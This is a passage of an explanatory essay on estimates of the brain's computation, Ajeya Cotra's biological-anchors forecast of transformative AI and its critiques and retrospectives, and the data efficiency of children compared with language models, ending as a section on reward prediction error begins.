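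Some of those methods were never available to evolution. At ten milliseconds a step, a brain would take about ten seconds to run an algorithm that needs a thousand steps in a row, which is too slow for an animal that has to notice a predator. A chip could finish in a tiny fraction of a second, and the algorithm might need far fewer operations overall.

The claim that nothing could do much better than the brain has the least support. To establish it even for conventional computers, someone would have to find the smallest number of bits a system must erase to think as well as a person. Sandberg concludes that we can't know this number until we understand intelligence.

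## How much computation does a brain perform, and can that figure date human-level AI?

Nobody knows the minimum computation that human-level thinking requires, but there are rough estimates of how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do what a brain does. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways of estimating this number. His report was part of an effort by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, to work out when advanced AI might arrive. His colleague Ajeya Cotra then used his estimates in a widely discussed forecast.

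### Counting events at synapses

The first method estimates how much arithmetic it would take to imitate the brain's parts closely enough to perform the same tasks. Most of the count comes from synapses. A human brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> of them, and a spike arrives at each one about 0.1 to 2 times a second. The number of events per second is therefore between

$$10^{14}\times 0.1 = 10^{13}\quad\text{and}\quad 10^{15}\times 2 = 2\times 10^{15}.$$

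If one multiplication by a weight is enough to model a synapse's response to a spike, these figures are also the brain's FLOP/s. If modeling each response takes 100 operations, the top of the range rises to about 10<sup>17</sup>. Carlsmith finds estimates from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s plausible.

A neuron also has to combine its inputs and either fire or stay silent. In 2004 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich compared how much arithmetic different neuron models need, which gives a rough idea of how much computation this adds. His own simplified model uses 13 operations per simulated millisecond, so 86 billion neurons need about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. The detailed Hodgkin–Huxley model from 1952 uses 1,200 operations, which gives 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Running it at every synapse, as in Sandberg's highest estimate, would take about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

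The weakest assumption is the level of detail needed to model a neuron, which can change the answer by a factor of a million. Neuroscientists can't yet test which model reproduces a neuron's response, because they have no way to record or stimulate all of its synapses at once. Some of the experts Carlsmith consulted started from simple models that have had some success and wanted evidence that anything more is necessary, while others started from the full biophysics and wanted evidence that any of it can be left out. Carlsmith found the arguments for lower numbers stronger, but he warns that the people who agreed to talk to him may already have leaned that way.

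### Three other methods

Another approach is to find a part of the brain whose job a program can already do, and scale up the program's computation to the whole brain. Moravec did this with the retina. Image recognition allows a similar calculation for the visual cortex. ResNet-152 classifies a picture with about 10<sup>10</sup> operations, so classifying ten pictures a second takes about 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s. If that job occupies 1 percent of the brain, the estimate for the whole brain is 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, and if it occupies 0.1 percent, the estimate is 10<sup>14</sup>.

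Nobody knows the right percentage, and the visual cortex does much more than name objects. Carlsmith treats such estimates as weak evidence that his range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> isn't much too low. Recent neural network models of retinal cells imply higher numbers, but he gives them even less weight, partly because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain.

By the Landauer limit, a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't be doing the equivalent of more than 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. But the limit doesn't apply to reversible steps, and a computer might need several operations to imitate one low-energy physical step. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, but he thinks matching the brain is unlikely to require more FLOP/s than this bound.

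The last method infers how much computation the brain performs from how fast information moves within it. This assumes that brains and computers move a similar amount of data for each computation, which is doubtful because brains economize heavily on wiring. Carlsmith had not vetted the available estimates. He mentions the method mainly to encourage further work and derives no range of his own from it.

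He concludes that it is more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software. He sees a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s is required.

In 2020 a single GPU that cost about $10,000 could perform 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, so ten of them could match his central figure. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, reached 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, above the top of his preferred range. If his estimates are right, hardware with enough arithmetic capacity to run a human-level mind was already on sale when he published them, but nobody knew how to use it for that purpose.

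### From running a mind to training one

Earlier forecasters had used only the estimated computation needed to run a brain. In 1988 Moravec projected that supercomputers would perform 10 trillion operations a second by about 2010, which he thought would be enough for human-level AI. According to Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. Both men knew that software mattered too, but Moravec argued that hardware would determine the pace of progress.

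Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked instead how much computation it would take to train such a system. TAI stands for transformative AI, which she associates with a rise in world economic growth from about 3 percent a year to about 30. Training computation is a better quantity to forecast because training produces the software. But it can't be measured in a brain, so she considered several biological quantities that might stand in for it, which she called anchors.

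The simplest is everything a brain computes while its owner grows up. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that is

$$10^{15}\times 10^{9} = 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Cotra did not think this would be enough. Artificial networks already trained on far more experience than a person has, and evolution may give babies useful expectations from birth. Her adviser Paul Christiano had also compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found that the inventions tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. She raised the median, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, by a factor of 1,000, to 10<sup>27</sup>.

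She then raised it again for an economic reason. AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II, had used about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, costing around $1 million. If a little more than that could transform the economy, some company would probably have paid for it. Ruling out the lowest values moved the median to about 10<sup>28</sup>, 10,000 times the biological figure.

### Brain-sized networks, genomes and evolution

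Most of Cotra's forecast rests on a second idea, which takes only the size of the network from the brain and estimates the training from experience with artificial networks:

$$\text{training FLOP} = F\times H\times K P^{\alpha}.$$

*F* is the FLOP/s needed to run the finished system. She set it at about 10<sup>16</sup>, ten times her figure for the brain, because she expected human designs to be less efficient than evolved ones. *P* is the number of weights, which she put at about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> by assuming the same ratio of weights to arithmetic as in existing networks. *KP*<sup>α</sup> is the number of separate pieces of experience the network has to learn from. With α near 0.8, a network with twice as many weights needs about 1.7 times as many pieces and twice as much arithmetic to run, so training it takes about 3.5 times as much arithmetic.

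*H*, the effective horizon, is how long each piece of experience lasts. Epoch AI explains it as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the system made it better or worse. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, while one that learns to run a company might not get feedback on whether a decision worked for months.

Cotra was less sure of the horizon, *H*, than of anything else in the formula. With a median horizon of 32 seconds, her median requirement is 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, which implies around 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> pieces of experience. With a horizon of about a year, the requirement rises to 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP. The horizon depends on the task and the training method, so a better measurement of the brain would do little to narrow this gap of seven orders of magnitude.

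The genome anchor keeps the long horizons but replaces the number of weights with the number of bytes in the human genome, about 7.5 × 10<sup>8</sup>. The rationale is that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than all possible brains, and engineers might do something similar.

The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all the nervous systems that led to ours. Cotra assumed that a typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, with a nervous system performing 10,000 FLOP/s, and that 10<sup>21</sup> such animals were alive at any time. Together they would perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s, or 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP over the roughly 10<sup>16</sup> seconds since the first neurons. In 2023 Ahuja and Schmidt revised the calculation to an upper bound of 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP.

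| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median training FLOP | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation by one brain from birth to 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> after adjustments | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | FLOP/s of a brain | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | FLOP/s of a brain, size of the genome | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | FLOP/s of a brain | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
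| Neural network, long horizon | FLOP/s of a brain, human generation time | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation by all ancestral nervous systems | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that even the evolution anchor was too low. All the figures assume 2020 algorithms.

### From FLOP to dates

To get a date, Cotra compared these requirements with a forecast of the computation that someone could afford. That depends on how fast chips get cheaper, how much more companies spend and how quickly better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed for the same result. Multiplying the three rates gives the growth of effective computation. If that growth were constant, the wait would be

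$$\text{years}=\frac{\log(\text{FLOP required}\,/\,\text{FLOP available})}{\log(\text{growth per year})}.$$

GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train. The medium-horizon median is 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> times as much. If effective computation grew by a factor of 3.6 each year, closing that gap would take 21 years, which would put the forecast at 2041.

Cotra's dates are later because her model lets growth slow down and gives weight to the larger anchors. Scott Alexander's 2022 summary, *Biological Anchors*, reports her results as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

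### What happened when models passed a lifetime of computation?

Companies have since trained models with far more computation than the unadjusted lifetime figure of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or 20 human lifetimes, to pretrain GPT-4 in 2022. It says xAI may have used 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for Grok 3, and another estimate is 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>. These estimates equal 300 and 460 lifetimes. Neither model transformed the economy or could do everything a person can.

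So a lifetime of brain computation was not enough with the methods those companies had. It could still be enough for some other method, because a brain manages on that amount, if the estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is right and we set aside what evolution contributed beforehand. The lifetime figure therefore still holds as a sufficiency bound, although it fails as a point estimate.

But Cotra had already rejected that point estimate, and her adjusted medians were much higher. Epoch AI projected that the largest training run of 2025 would use about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, below all six medians. Grok 3's training run used more than that, but still less than any of the six medians if we count only physical operations.

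The comparison should also allow for better algorithms, which change the result, because the anchors are in FLOP at 2020 efficiency. If algorithms improved threefold each year, as later measurements suggest, four years of progress made each operation in Grok 3's training worth 81 operations in 2020. Its 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP then count as 2.4 × 10<sup>28</sup>, and the model passed even the adjusted lifetime median. At the rate Cotra assumed, about 1.3 times a year, they count as only 9 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and the model fell short of that median. Whether a biological anchor has failed therefore depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is unrelated to biology.

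### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky considers it a mistake to use any biological quantity to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level ability across most tasks, will arrive. A human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI would arrive as soon as computers could draw 20 watts, because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing them by computation seems reasonable only because we know so little about how either one turns computation into thought.

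Yudkowsky argues that these forecasts leave out knowledge. The better people understand how to build a mind, the less computing power they need, and nobody has a graph of that understanding over time. Knowledge also rarely gets lost, so a forecast of the computation needed that assumes today's methods is more likely to be too high than too low. By 2006, for example, somebody had estimated the computation in evolution at around 10<sup>43</sup> operations and concluded that AGI was far off. Yudkowsky dismissed the number at the time because he was confident that a method needing less computation would turn up, though he didn't know which.

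Language models offer some support for the claim about resources. A network with 32 billion weights performs about 64 billion operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. To produce 200 words a minute, at two tokens a word, it needs

$$6.4\times10^{10}\times 6.7\approx 4\times10^{11}\ \text{FLOP/s}.$$

That is about 2,000 times less than Carlsmith's central figure of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for a brain, and 25 times less than the bottom of his range. The model can't do most of what a brain does, and larger models converse better. But anyone who assumed that fluent conversation required 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would have greatly overestimated the hardware needed. Anyone who assumed that training required a lifetime's worth of brain computation would have underestimated it, because training the model took more than that.

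The objection is weaker against the neural network anchors than against Moravec, because the anchors use only one number from the brain and take the rest from measurements of artificial networks. If the brain figure is wrong by a factor of ten, the estimate shifts by about a factor of 100, because *F* and the amount of data both change. That error is serious, but it moves the forecast date by only a few years if the quantity is growing several-fold every year.

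### Can anchors give a bound instead of a date?

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific weaknesses that critics had found, but defended the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. In a separate reply, he said that Yudkowsky had mostly criticized assumptions about AI development that Cotra's report does not make.

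The argument can be read as setting an upper bound on the computation needed, which applies even if nobody finds a cleverer method than training a brain-sized network on tasks that last for months. Cotra estimated an 80 percent chance that this method, or one that needs less computation, would work with 2020 algorithms. Any new idea would only reduce the requirement. Yudkowsky's objection that knowledge pushes the number down therefore supports treating the number as a maximum.

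This is a better use of the anchors than a point estimate, but it supports fewer conclusions. A maximum requirement can support a claim that transformative AI will probably arrive before some date, but not a claim that it is unlikely to arrive soon. The 10 percent chance by 2031 would therefore need some other justification, and many readers cared most about that early part of the forecast.

The largest anchor, 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, may also be too low to serve as a maximum, because it covers only nervous systems. Repeating evolution inside a computer would also require simulating a world for the animals to live in, which might take more computation than their brains. Cotra lists other omissions, such as the chemistry of very simple ancestors. However, she notes that the anchor could instead be too high, because nature used enormous populations and a very noisy test of fitness, and engineers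 could improve on both. Her best evidence that it is far too high is AlphaStar. By her estimate, AlphaStar's entire training run used as much computation as a hundredth of a second of evolution, so if the anchor were right, it should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons.

### Cannell's shorter forecast

Jacob Cannell accepted the comparison that Yudkowsky rejects and reached a similar conclusion about dates. In a 2022 forecast based on what he called cumulative optimization power, he treated an animal's lifetime of learning as its training run. He argued that total training computation accounts for the relative abilities of both animals and artificial networks. He extended the trend and estimated about a 75 percent chance of AGI by 2032, twenty years before Cotra's median date.

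His forecast is shorter mainly because it stays near the lifetime anchor, which Cotra gave a weight of 5 percent. Its appeal is that it uses a single rule for brains and machines. But the rule depends on ranking very different systems by ability, and there is no agreed way to decide whether a program that plays Go at a superhuman level ranks above or below a mouse. GPT-4 and Grok 3 also fit the rule poorly, unless a model can use a few hundred times as much computation as a person and still count as roughly on trend.

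### Why Cotra's dates came out too late

By 2026, a median in the 2050s looked too late to most people who follow the question. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander traces the error to growth rates, relying on a 2025 review in which John Crox compared the forecasts with data from Epoch AI. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 extension of her model, had expected effective computation to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7.

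They had been nearly right about spending and about the price of chips. They had ignored the fact that companies would run each training job for longer, which made a modest difference. The large error was in algorithms, where they assumed an improvement of about 1.3 times a year and Epoch AI's figure was 3.0. Dividing 3.6 by 1.3 implies that they expected physical computation to grow 2.8 times a year, against an actual 3.6. So algorithms account for a shortfall of 2.3 times a year and hardware for one of 1.3. (The number 3.6 appears twice by coincidence, as the forecast for effective computation and the measured growth of physical computation.)

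Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source had found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, or a factor of about 1.7 per year. She assumed even slower progress for a transformative system, because no one could directly optimize for one that didn't exist yet. Later research found that measured progress is much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

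Some critics had noticed the weakness early. Yudkowsky complained that, at her rate of algorithmic progress, someone could match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with pre-2017 methods and only about twice the computation. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on just one or two parameters, though he thought the important one was the price of chips. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, expected faster algorithmic progress and criticized the model for treating such rates as fixed rather than uncertain.

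When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's version of the model, it gave 2030. The simple formula above gives a similar answer, since at 10.7 times a year the gap between GPT-3 and the medium-horizon median closes in 11 years instead of 21. Both calculations assume that growth continues at its recent pace, but *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that it will slow.

Alexander also considers how Yudkowsky's argument has held up. The new paradigm Yudkowsky expected had not replaced deep learning by 2026, and progress had stayed fairly smooth, as Cotra expected. But Yudkowsky had reasoned that if current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first. Current methods turned out to be faster than that, so his shorter forecast looks better than hers.

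### Has anyone tested the biological part?

The retrospective mostly tests predictions about engineering and spending. The model uses the brain only to estimate the amount of computation required, and tests of that estimate have been much weaker.

Individual anchors lead to quite different forecasts, although Alexander finds that the choice of anchor matters surprisingly little to the average, because the highest and lowest cancel out and the medium-horizon anchor alone gives almost the same date. Even with growth of 10.7 times a year, the factor of 10 million between the short and long horizons amounts to seven years. Carlsmith's range for the brain extends a factor of 100 either side of 10<sup>15</sup>, which shifts a neural network anchor by about a factor of 10,000 each way. That is four years each way, or seven at the slower growth Cotra assumed. Her error about algorithms moved the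 date by roughly as much as the uncertainty about the brain could have, so an accurate figure for the brain would not have corrected the forecast.

He also argues that AI progress has ruled out the short-horizon anchor, since AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are moving on to tasks that take hours. This seems to misread the horizon, which in Cotra's model is the length of experience a network needs to learn from a mistake. She thought it quite possible that skills learned over seconds would transfer to much longer tasks. A model that learned mainly by predicting the next word and can now work for hours is, if anything, evidence for a short horizon.

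No one has clearly reached the 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP that the short-horizon anchor requires, either. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a data center planned for Abilene, Texas, would have enough chips in 2026 to pretrain a model with 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, that would be equivalent to about 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or about a third of the requirement.

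The biological anchors have faced some real tests at the edges. The lifetime anchor has lost roughly half its probability if Grok 3 passed its median, although it had only 5 percent to begin with. AlphaStar counts heavily against the evolution anchor as a best guess. Cotra also tested the genome anchor on mice, whose genomes are about as large as ours. On her assumptions, a network that picks up new video games as a person does might run on about 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s, not much more than a tenth of a mouse brain. If the genome set the number of weights, training it on hour-long pieces of experience would have taken

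$$10^{11}\times 3{,}600\times (7.5\times10^{8}) = 2.7\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP},$$

or a little over $2 million in 2020. Several groups had tried to build networks that learn complex games within minutes, and none had succeeded. She took this as substantial evidence against the anchor.

The arrival of transformative AI would be a weak test of the most heavily weighted anchors. The six anchors' median estimates of the training compute required run from 10<sup>28</sup> to 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, each with a wide spread, so almost any outcome would land near one of them. Arrival at 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP would match the short-horizon anchor, but that could happen by luck even if the brain's FLOP/s had no bearing on the requirement.

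A better test would check whether artificial networks need more computation to match the abilities of larger brains. Cotra's framework makes a prediction of this kind, that the networks of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and substantially less capable than mice. She found this "not obviously inconsistent" with what those networks could do. It is hard to say more because GPT-3's abilities, such as writing a paragraph, are so different from a bee's, such as finding its way back to a hive.

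## Does the brain show that AI could learn from far less data?

Training GPT-4 took about 20 human lifetimes of computation, by the estimates above. The gap between people and language models is much larger when measured in words. BabyLM, an annual competition to train language models on about as much language as a child gets, compares a 13-year-old with Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind released in 2022. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion words, more than 10,000 for every word the 13-year-old has heard. The competition limits models to 100 million words, or about 21,000 a day for 13 years.

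Chinchilla is now an old model. Current models typically train on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). A model trained on 10 trillion words would have seen 100,000 times the BabyLM limit.

These ratios make people look far more sample-efficient, meaning they need much less experience to reach a given level of skill. But a large language model also learns medicine, programming and dozens of languages, so the two learners don't end up with the same skills. *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) removed part of this difference by training models only on text that fits the American elementary-school curriculum. It still used 88 billion tokens, which at two tokens per word is several hundred times as many words as a child of that age has heard. However, the study aimed to control what the models learned rather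 than to minimize the data, so less text might have been enough.

### Does eyesight close the gap?

Children also learn from what they see. Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks, argued in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data as the largest language models. He assumed that the child has been awake for 16,000 hours and that each of the two million fibers in the optic nerves carries 10 bytes a second:

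$$16{,}000\times 3{,}600\times (2\times10^{6})\times 10\approx 1.2\times10^{15}\ \text{bytes}.$$

For the language model, he assumed 10<sup>13</sup> tokens at 2 bytes each, or 20 terabytes. The Transmitter cites similar estimates for GPT-4, in the dozens of terabytes.

The least certain number is the 10 bytes a second for each fiber. If a fiber fires ten times a second, each spike would have to carry eight bits to reach that rate. At 1 byte a second, the child would have received about 6 times as much data as the language model, instead of nearly 60 times as much. At a tenth of a byte a second, the language model would have received more than the child.

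Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Zador and colleagues point out that the retina compresses its output by orders of magnitude before sending it to the brain, but one second of looking at a room is still much like the next. Children who are blind from birth learn to talk and reason without LeCun's 10<sup>15</sup> bytes of visual data. Touch and hearing may give them some of the same information, but vision can't be the main reason that children manage with so few words.

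Researchers have begun to train and test models on what children see and hear. DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil* reports that one simple model learned to recognize objects such as balls from a single baby's head camera. It also reports that vision-language models did poorly on EgoBabyVLM, a newer test built on about 1,000 hours of such video. At Princeton, researchers trained models on recordings from children's first 1,000 days. Pplware's *Esta IA aprendeu milhares de palavras apenas a ouvir um bebé* reports that these models learned to recognize thousands of words after the researchers began replaying short clips repeatedly. A two-year-old does much more than recognize words, so a child's data doesn't yet seem to be enough for a model to match a child.

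### Two explanations of fast learning

Many animals have little time to learn anything. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt at birth. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) concludes that most animal behavior comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. For example, closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups raised by a mother of another species still dig like their biological parents.

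Innate structure can also speed up learning. A young rat's hippocampus forms a map of space the first time the rat explores outside the nest. The ability to make maps is innate, but the contents of each map depend on where the rat has been.

Zador regards evolution as a slow form of learning from the lives of quadrillions of animals. An artificial network that starts from random weights has to learn what a child gets from both evolution and childhood, so it is unfair to compare the network's data with the child's alone. He likens inheritance to transfer learning, in which engineers start a new network from the weights of one trained on a related task. On this view, childhood is closer to fine-tuning, the short extra training that adapts an existing model to a new task.

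Steven Byrnes, the physicist who disputed Cannell's model of wiring, thinks most of the brain starts with much less. He divides the brain into two subsystems, as the magazine Asterisk describes. The learning subsystem, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, begins much like an untrained network and produces little of use at birth. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and supplies reflexes and innate drives. If Byrnes is right, children's sample efficiency must come mostly from a better learning algorithm and better training signals.

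In a 2023 study of the mouse brain, Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate share of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits this division, because it suggests that much of the brain's detailed evolved design is in the steering side.

Newborns' skills are weaker evidence for Zador's account than they seem, because Byrnes also expects innate skills. Monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer them at first sight, which Zador takes as a sign of innate knowledge. Byrnes's account can explain this too, because the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual structure on the steering side, can detect faces before the cortex has learned what they are.

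Modern skills such as driving are harder for Zador to explain, because humans didn't evolve to drive, yet most people learn in a few dozen hours. His best answer is that we inherit wiring rules general enough to help with new tasks, which would also explain why the visual and auditory parts of the cortex are wired so similarly. But a wiring rule that helps with almost any task is hard to distinguish from a better learning algorithm, so the two accounts are nearly the same on this point.

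### The genomic bottleneck

The size of the genome limits how much information evolution can pass on. Human DNA has roughly 3 billion base pairs, which can hold at most 750 megabytes at two bits each, the figure Cotra used for her genome anchor.

Zador compares this with a complete list of the brain's connections. To pick out one target among 10<sup>11</sup> neurons takes log<sub>2</sub> 10<sup>11</sup>, or about 37 bits. For 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the list needs

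$$37\times10^{14}=3.7\times10^{15}\ \text{bits},$$

or about 460 terabytes. That is roughly 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, even without the strength of each synapse. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

A genome can be large enough to specify every connection in a very small brain. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that a table of every possible connection among a nematode worm's 302 neurons takes about 90,000 bits. The worm's genome could hold that table about 2,000 times over.

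The genome has to encode a large brain as rules, which can be much shorter than the networks they produce. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbors" is enough to lay out a grid of any size. The genome can specify types of cells, the chemical markers that guide axons to their targets, the main connections between regions, how synapses change with experience, and the circuits behind reflexes and rewards. It can't list the individual synapses of the cortex. It also can't supply knowledge that changes too quickly for evolution to follow, such as the vocabulary of English or the location of this year's fruit.

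The bottleneck also weakens the comparison with fine-tuning. A language model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, about 85 times the capacity of the genome. A baby can't inherit anything like that many weights unless they compress extremely well.

### Growing a network from a small genome

Shuvaev and colleagues tested how well a trained network can be compressed. They gave each unit a binary label, loosely modeled on the chemical markers that neurons carry. A much smaller network, which served as the genome, took the labels of two units and calculated the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the genome to reproduce its weights, rebuilt the large network from the genome and repeated the cycle. Finally, they tested the rebuilt network before any further training.

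| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Accuracy before further training | Accuracy of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 600,000 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 600,000 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Color photographs in ten categories | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Random weights would score 10 percent on either task. In a video game, a network rebuilt from a genome about 3,500 times smaller played almost as well in its first few games as a fully trained network.

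These results show that a small genome can produce a network that works from the start, but they are less encouraging about sample efficiency. The rebuilt networks started out more accurate, but from there they learned no faster than a randomly initialized network that had been trained to the same accuracy. The genome also had to be learned from a network trained on the full set of examples, so the method saves data overall only if the same genome helps with later tasks.

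A genome learned from photographs was 92 times smaller than the original weights, but it helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as copying all of those weights did. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the genome did better than direct copying, and the network reached 50 percent accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data instead of 4.8. But a genome learned from handwritten digits slightly slowed a network learning to recognize clothing.

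In another test, a simulated cheetah had to run forward. Ordinarily trained networks often learned to tumble or slide on their backs. Networks that had passed through the genome ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50 percent stronger. This supports Zador's suggestion that a bottleneck favors general solutions, although the clothing result shows that it doesn't always do so.

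Even the strongest compression here is far below the human brain's factor of 600,000. The smallest possible genome grows only with the logarithm of the number of units, so larger networks might allow much more compression. But the researchers did not test language models. Their method also copied what each network had learned back into its genome, which natural selection can't do.

### Training on 100 million words

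BabyLM tests the language gap more directly. Its main track allows 100 million words, and a smaller one allows 10 million. The organizers provide text that includes transcripts of adults talking to children, children's stories and film subtitles.

In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), some models trained on 100 million words matched a Llama model with 70 billion weights on BLiMP, a grammar test. Each question pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and the model has to give the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The small models still did worse than both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding.

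Models in the 2026 round again did better on grammar than on other knowledge. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that in early May, the best English BLiMP score from about 100 million words was 80.75 percent. On EWoK, which tests basic knowledge of the physical and social world, the top score in the main track was only 59.54 percent when *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) came out. Random guessing would give about 50 percent on either test. Much of English grammar therefore seems learnable from about as many words as a child encounters, but models have so far learned little common sense from that much text.

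Large language models can also pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without changing their weights. Charpentier and colleagues found that this ability, called in-context learning, did not develop reliably in the BabyLM models. They cite earlier research in which the circuits behind it formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In these networks, fast learning seems to depend on a lot of slow learning beforehand, which is also how Zador explains fast learning in animals.

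Both the successes and the failures are imperfect tests of how children learn. The 2025 rules allow a model to train on its 100 million words ten times, whereas a child hears most sentences once. A child also sees and touches things and gets replies from people. Some of the 2025 entries learned from a larger model's feedback, but this worked less well than ordinary training on text. Wilcox et al. (2025) conclude that models can learn robust linguistic generalizations from human-scale data, but not yet through mechanisms that people could plausibly use.

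### What human learning proves possible

Humans learn language and common sense from about 100 million words, a childhood of other experience and less than a gigabyte of DNA, so that much information is enough for at least one kind of learner. The genome's small size limits how much evolution could have added through it, although the gigabyte figure leaves out the living cell that has to read the DNA. If a computer can do what a brain does, a fairly short program could probably learn as efficiently as a child.

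That doesn't make the program easy to find. Ours evolved through selection among an immense number of animals over hundreds of millions of years, and researchers disagree about which part of the result matters most. Zador's account would lead engineers to look for better starting networks, while Byrnes's would lead them to look for a better learning algorithm and better training signals.

The human example also doesn't show when AI could learn from far less data, because it was just as true in 1950. A forecast would need evidence of how quickly machines are becoming more sample-efficient. The BabyLM competition provides a little, and it isn't encouraging. In 2025, no new entry in the 100-million-word track beat the organizers' baselines, the strongest of which used the previous year's winning design. But the competitors were small academic teams, so this is weak evidence about what a large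 company could do.

Machines can match people at a task without learning as efficiently as they do. In 2019, Zador argued that a machine would need the brain's design principles to do what people do. At the time, artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old's command of language. Language models have since far surpassed a four-year-old at writing, mostly by training on more text. Learning as efficiently as a child would be more valuable where few recorded examples exist, such as for a robot working in an unfamiliar kitchen.

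## How do brains acquire goals, and would artificial networks acquire them the same way?

Byrnes attributes children's fast learning partly to training signals from the steering subsystem. Those signals also help determine what a person comes to want. A newborn likes sweet tastes and warmth, and thirty years later the same person may want to pay off a mortgage, a goal that nothing in the genome describes. If we knew how those early likes lead to such later goals, we might be able to predict what goals an artificial network would acquire from its training.

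### Reward prediction error

Neuroscientists know most about one step in this process, in which an animal learns to value whatever predicts a reward. Reinforcement learning describes this step with a value estimate *V*(*s*), the total future reward that the learner expects from situation *s*. When the learner moves from *s* to a new situation *s*′ and receives a reward *r*, the reward prediction error is

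$$\delta = r+\gamma V(s')-V(s).$$

The first two terms add the reward the learner has just received to the future reward it now expects, and the last term is the reward it expected a moment earlier. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner then changes *V*(*s*) by a fraction of δ, so the estimate rises when the outcome is better than expected and falls when it is worse.

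Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets juice worth 1 unit. The light comes on at random, so the monkey expects nothing just before it. Let γ be 1, and let each error change the estimate by half the error's size. On the first trial the light has a value of 0 and causes no error, while the juice causes an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. This raises the value of the light to 0.5. On the second trial the light causes an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and the juice causes an error of 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

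| Trial | Value of the light beforehand | Error at the light | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
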